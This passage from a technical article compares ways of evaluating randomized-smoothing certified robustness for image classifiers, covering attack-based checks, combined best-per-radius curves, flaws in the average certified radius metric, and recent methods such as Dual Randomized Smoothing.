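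To confirm that B is better in this example, the evaluator should attack A harder or certify B with more samples, since attacking B harder can't confirm its lead. The evaluator can put unequal effort into the two models because each bound holds however much work went into the other. A tighter certificate can also help. Delattre and colleagues observe that the full radius formula improves on the simplified one especially when σ is large, so switching to it would raise the lower bounds most for models smoothed with the most noise.

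Salman and colleagues' models keep their lead over noise-trained models under this test. At radius 0.5, for example, one of their models has a certified accuracy of 58%, and their SmoothAdv attack reduced the accuracy of every noise-trained model to below 58%.

#### Testing a model with the attack it trained on

Comparing models only by their accuracy under attack can favour SmoothAdv-trained models, which, unlike noise-trained models, were trained on thousands of perturbations from the SmoothAdv attack. This training might raise accuracy under SmoothAdv by making the vote harder to change. It might also do so only by making the attack's gradient less informative, for instance by flattening the softmax probabilities around each image while leaving the votes easy to flip.

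More steps and noise samples may not separate these explanations, since the test still uses the same loss. A different attack can separate them. For example, the evaluator could run APGD on the difference of logits, or check for gradient masking with images that fool the noise-trained model. Salman and colleagues avoid this problem in their ranking because they use certificates for the SmoothAdv-trained models, and certificates don't depend on any attack.

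### Curves that describe no single model

Most of the results above take the best model at each radius. The bold figures in the first table, for example, are 81% natural accuracy, 60% at radius 0.25, 23% at 1.0 and 10% at 2.0. No single model has all of these accuracies, and someone who deploys a model has to choose one row. The model with 81% natural accuracy certifies no images at radius 0.5, and the one with 10% at 2.0 labels only 47% of unaltered images correctly.

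The curve also favors methods with more trained models. Salman and colleagues chose from up to 640 combinations of four noise levels, four training magnitudes, two attacks, five step counts and four numbers of noise samples, and compared the winners with Cohen and colleagues' four models. Choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. On the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, picking the best of 640 equally good models would add only about 1.5 points. On 500 ImageNet images, the best of 24 equally good models could gain about 4 points by chance, compared with a reported lead of 7 points at radius 0.5 (56% to 49%). Both estimates are on the high side, because the scores of models tested on the same images tend to rise or fall together by chance. It would be cleaner to choose the settings on separate images and score only the chosen model on the test set.

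Later results show how much the selection can matter. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, certified CIFAR-10 models from several training methods at σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, with one model per method and noise level. Taking the best σ at each radius gives:

| Training | Natural accuracy | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
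| Noise training | 81.3% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| SmoothAdv training | 73.4% | 65.6% | 57.0% | 33.7% | 18.4% |
| CAT-RS | 76.3% | 68.1% | 58.8% | 38.5% | 19.3% |
| Sun and colleagues' method | 76.6% | 69.1% | 59.3% | 38.9% | 20.6% |

At radius 0.25, noise training now beats SmoothAdv training by one point, whereas Salman and colleagues found it 12 points behind. The noise-trained models here learned from four noisy copies of each image at a time, and the SmoothAdv models no longer come from a large grid or include one with σ = 0.12. At radii of 0.5 and above, SmoothAdv training keeps a clear lead over noise training, so that part of the original result looks solid.

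Sun and colleagues nevertheless recommend reporting the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. They reason that a developer first decides which radius matters and then builds the best model for it. This is a sensible way to compare training methods, provided each method gets a similar number of attempts. It doesn't show how any one model behaves at several radii, which an attack at several magnitudes does test. A paper can easily plot both the combined curve and the curve of one chosen model.

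### Average certified radius

Many papers report the average certified radius over the test set, counting failures as zero, instead of choosing a single radius. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that proposed a customised model and claimed the best results. Seven of these based the claim on this average, although their models did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

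The average can reward a useless model. Take two equally common classes and σ = 1. One classifier gives every image the same label, so it is wrong on half the images. The other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image, so its smoothed version labels every image correctly. Sun and colleagues calculated the averages for three numbers of certification samples:

| Samples per image | Always the same label | Right on 90% of copies |
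|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice, although the classifiers themselves stay the same. With 100,000 samples, the useless classifier has an average certified radius of about 1.9, while the good classifier's average can never exceed 1.28. With enough samples, certified accuracy at radius 1.0 would rank them correctly, with the good classifier at 100% and the useless one at 50%.

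This happens because the certified radius grows very fast when the vote is nearly unanimous. Raising the winning label's share from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.7σ to the radius, which is as much as the entire radius at a 76% share. A method can therefore raise the average radius by improving on easy images and giving up on hard ones. Sun and colleagues demonstrated this by deliberately dropping hard images partway through training. They kept only 58% of the training set at σ = 1.0 and obtained the highest average on CIFAR-10 at all three noise levels.

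At σ = 0.5, their model's average is 0.760 and the noise-trained model's is 0.562. But the noise-trained model is better on unaltered images (68.7% vs. 59.3%) and at radius 0.25 (57.6% vs. 54.8%). Anyone who expects small attacks would miss this by looking only at the average. Sun and colleagues accept that the newer methods made real progress at large radii, but they object to a summary that counts only that progress.

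They suggest that papers using different numbers of samples publish the distribution of vote shares instead. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy for other settings without running the network. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 at σ = 1 with 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires a vote share of about 81%. Their own model reaches that share on 31.6% of images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy. One model is better than another under every setting if it reaches each vote share from 50% upwards on more images.

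Average accuracy over the whole test set can also hide poor accuracy on one class. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) therefore compares training methods by the certified accuracy of their worst class. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, it reports the highest score over three noise levels at each radius, so these results also combine several models.

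### Where the best results stand in 2026

Most of the recent leading methods put a denoiser in front of the classifier or borrow ideas from diffusion models. *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025) reports the best certified accuracy on ImageNet among the methods it compares. On CIFAR-10, its method improves on standard diffusion-denoised smoothing by up to 6.4%, with the largest gain at radius 0.5, but a vote among ten separately trained classifiers beats it at radius 0.75.

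*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) addresses the problem behind the combined curves, that no single σ does well at both small and large radii. The system first picks a noise level from a fixed list by a vote over noisy copies of the image, then picks the label by a vote over copies with that much noise. CERTIFY runs on both votes, each with half of the permitted error, and the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. If the noise level is certified to 0.8 and the label to 1.1, the image has a radius of 0.8.

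They report relative gains over earlier per-image methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0 on CIFAR-10, and gains of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet. A relative gain of 20% would raise certified accuracy from 40% to 48%. Each prediction takes about 60% more computation. Since this is one system with one curve, an evaluator can attack it at every magnitude and compare the results directly. The attack has to target the first vote too, as with Hase and colleagues' selector, but here the certificate covers the choice of noise level.

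Other work tries to reduce the computation needed for certification or to replace certification. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses a locally linear approximation of the network to calculate how noise passes through it, and reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing with nearly a tenth of the computation. Some of its comparisons use l1 radii, which measure the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so they can't be compared directly with the l2 figures above. Because the method relies on an approximation, it would be worth testing its certified radii with attacks inside them.

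*LipNeXt* (2026) builds networks whose guarantees involve no sampling. It criticises smoothing for the computation it requires and for the small chance that a certificate is false, which it considers unacceptable where security is critical. That chance hardly affects rankings, because at α = 0.001 the expected number of false certificates among 10,000 test images is at most ten, or 0.1 percentage points of certified accuracy.

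The newer methods' leads in certified accuracy are less secure than SmoothAdv training's lead over noise training. At radius 1.0, Sun and colleagues' 2024 method has a certified accuracy of 38.9%, compared with 33.7% for SmoothAdv training. That order is certain only if an attack at ε = 1.0 lowers the SmoothAdv-trained model's accuracy below 38.9%.
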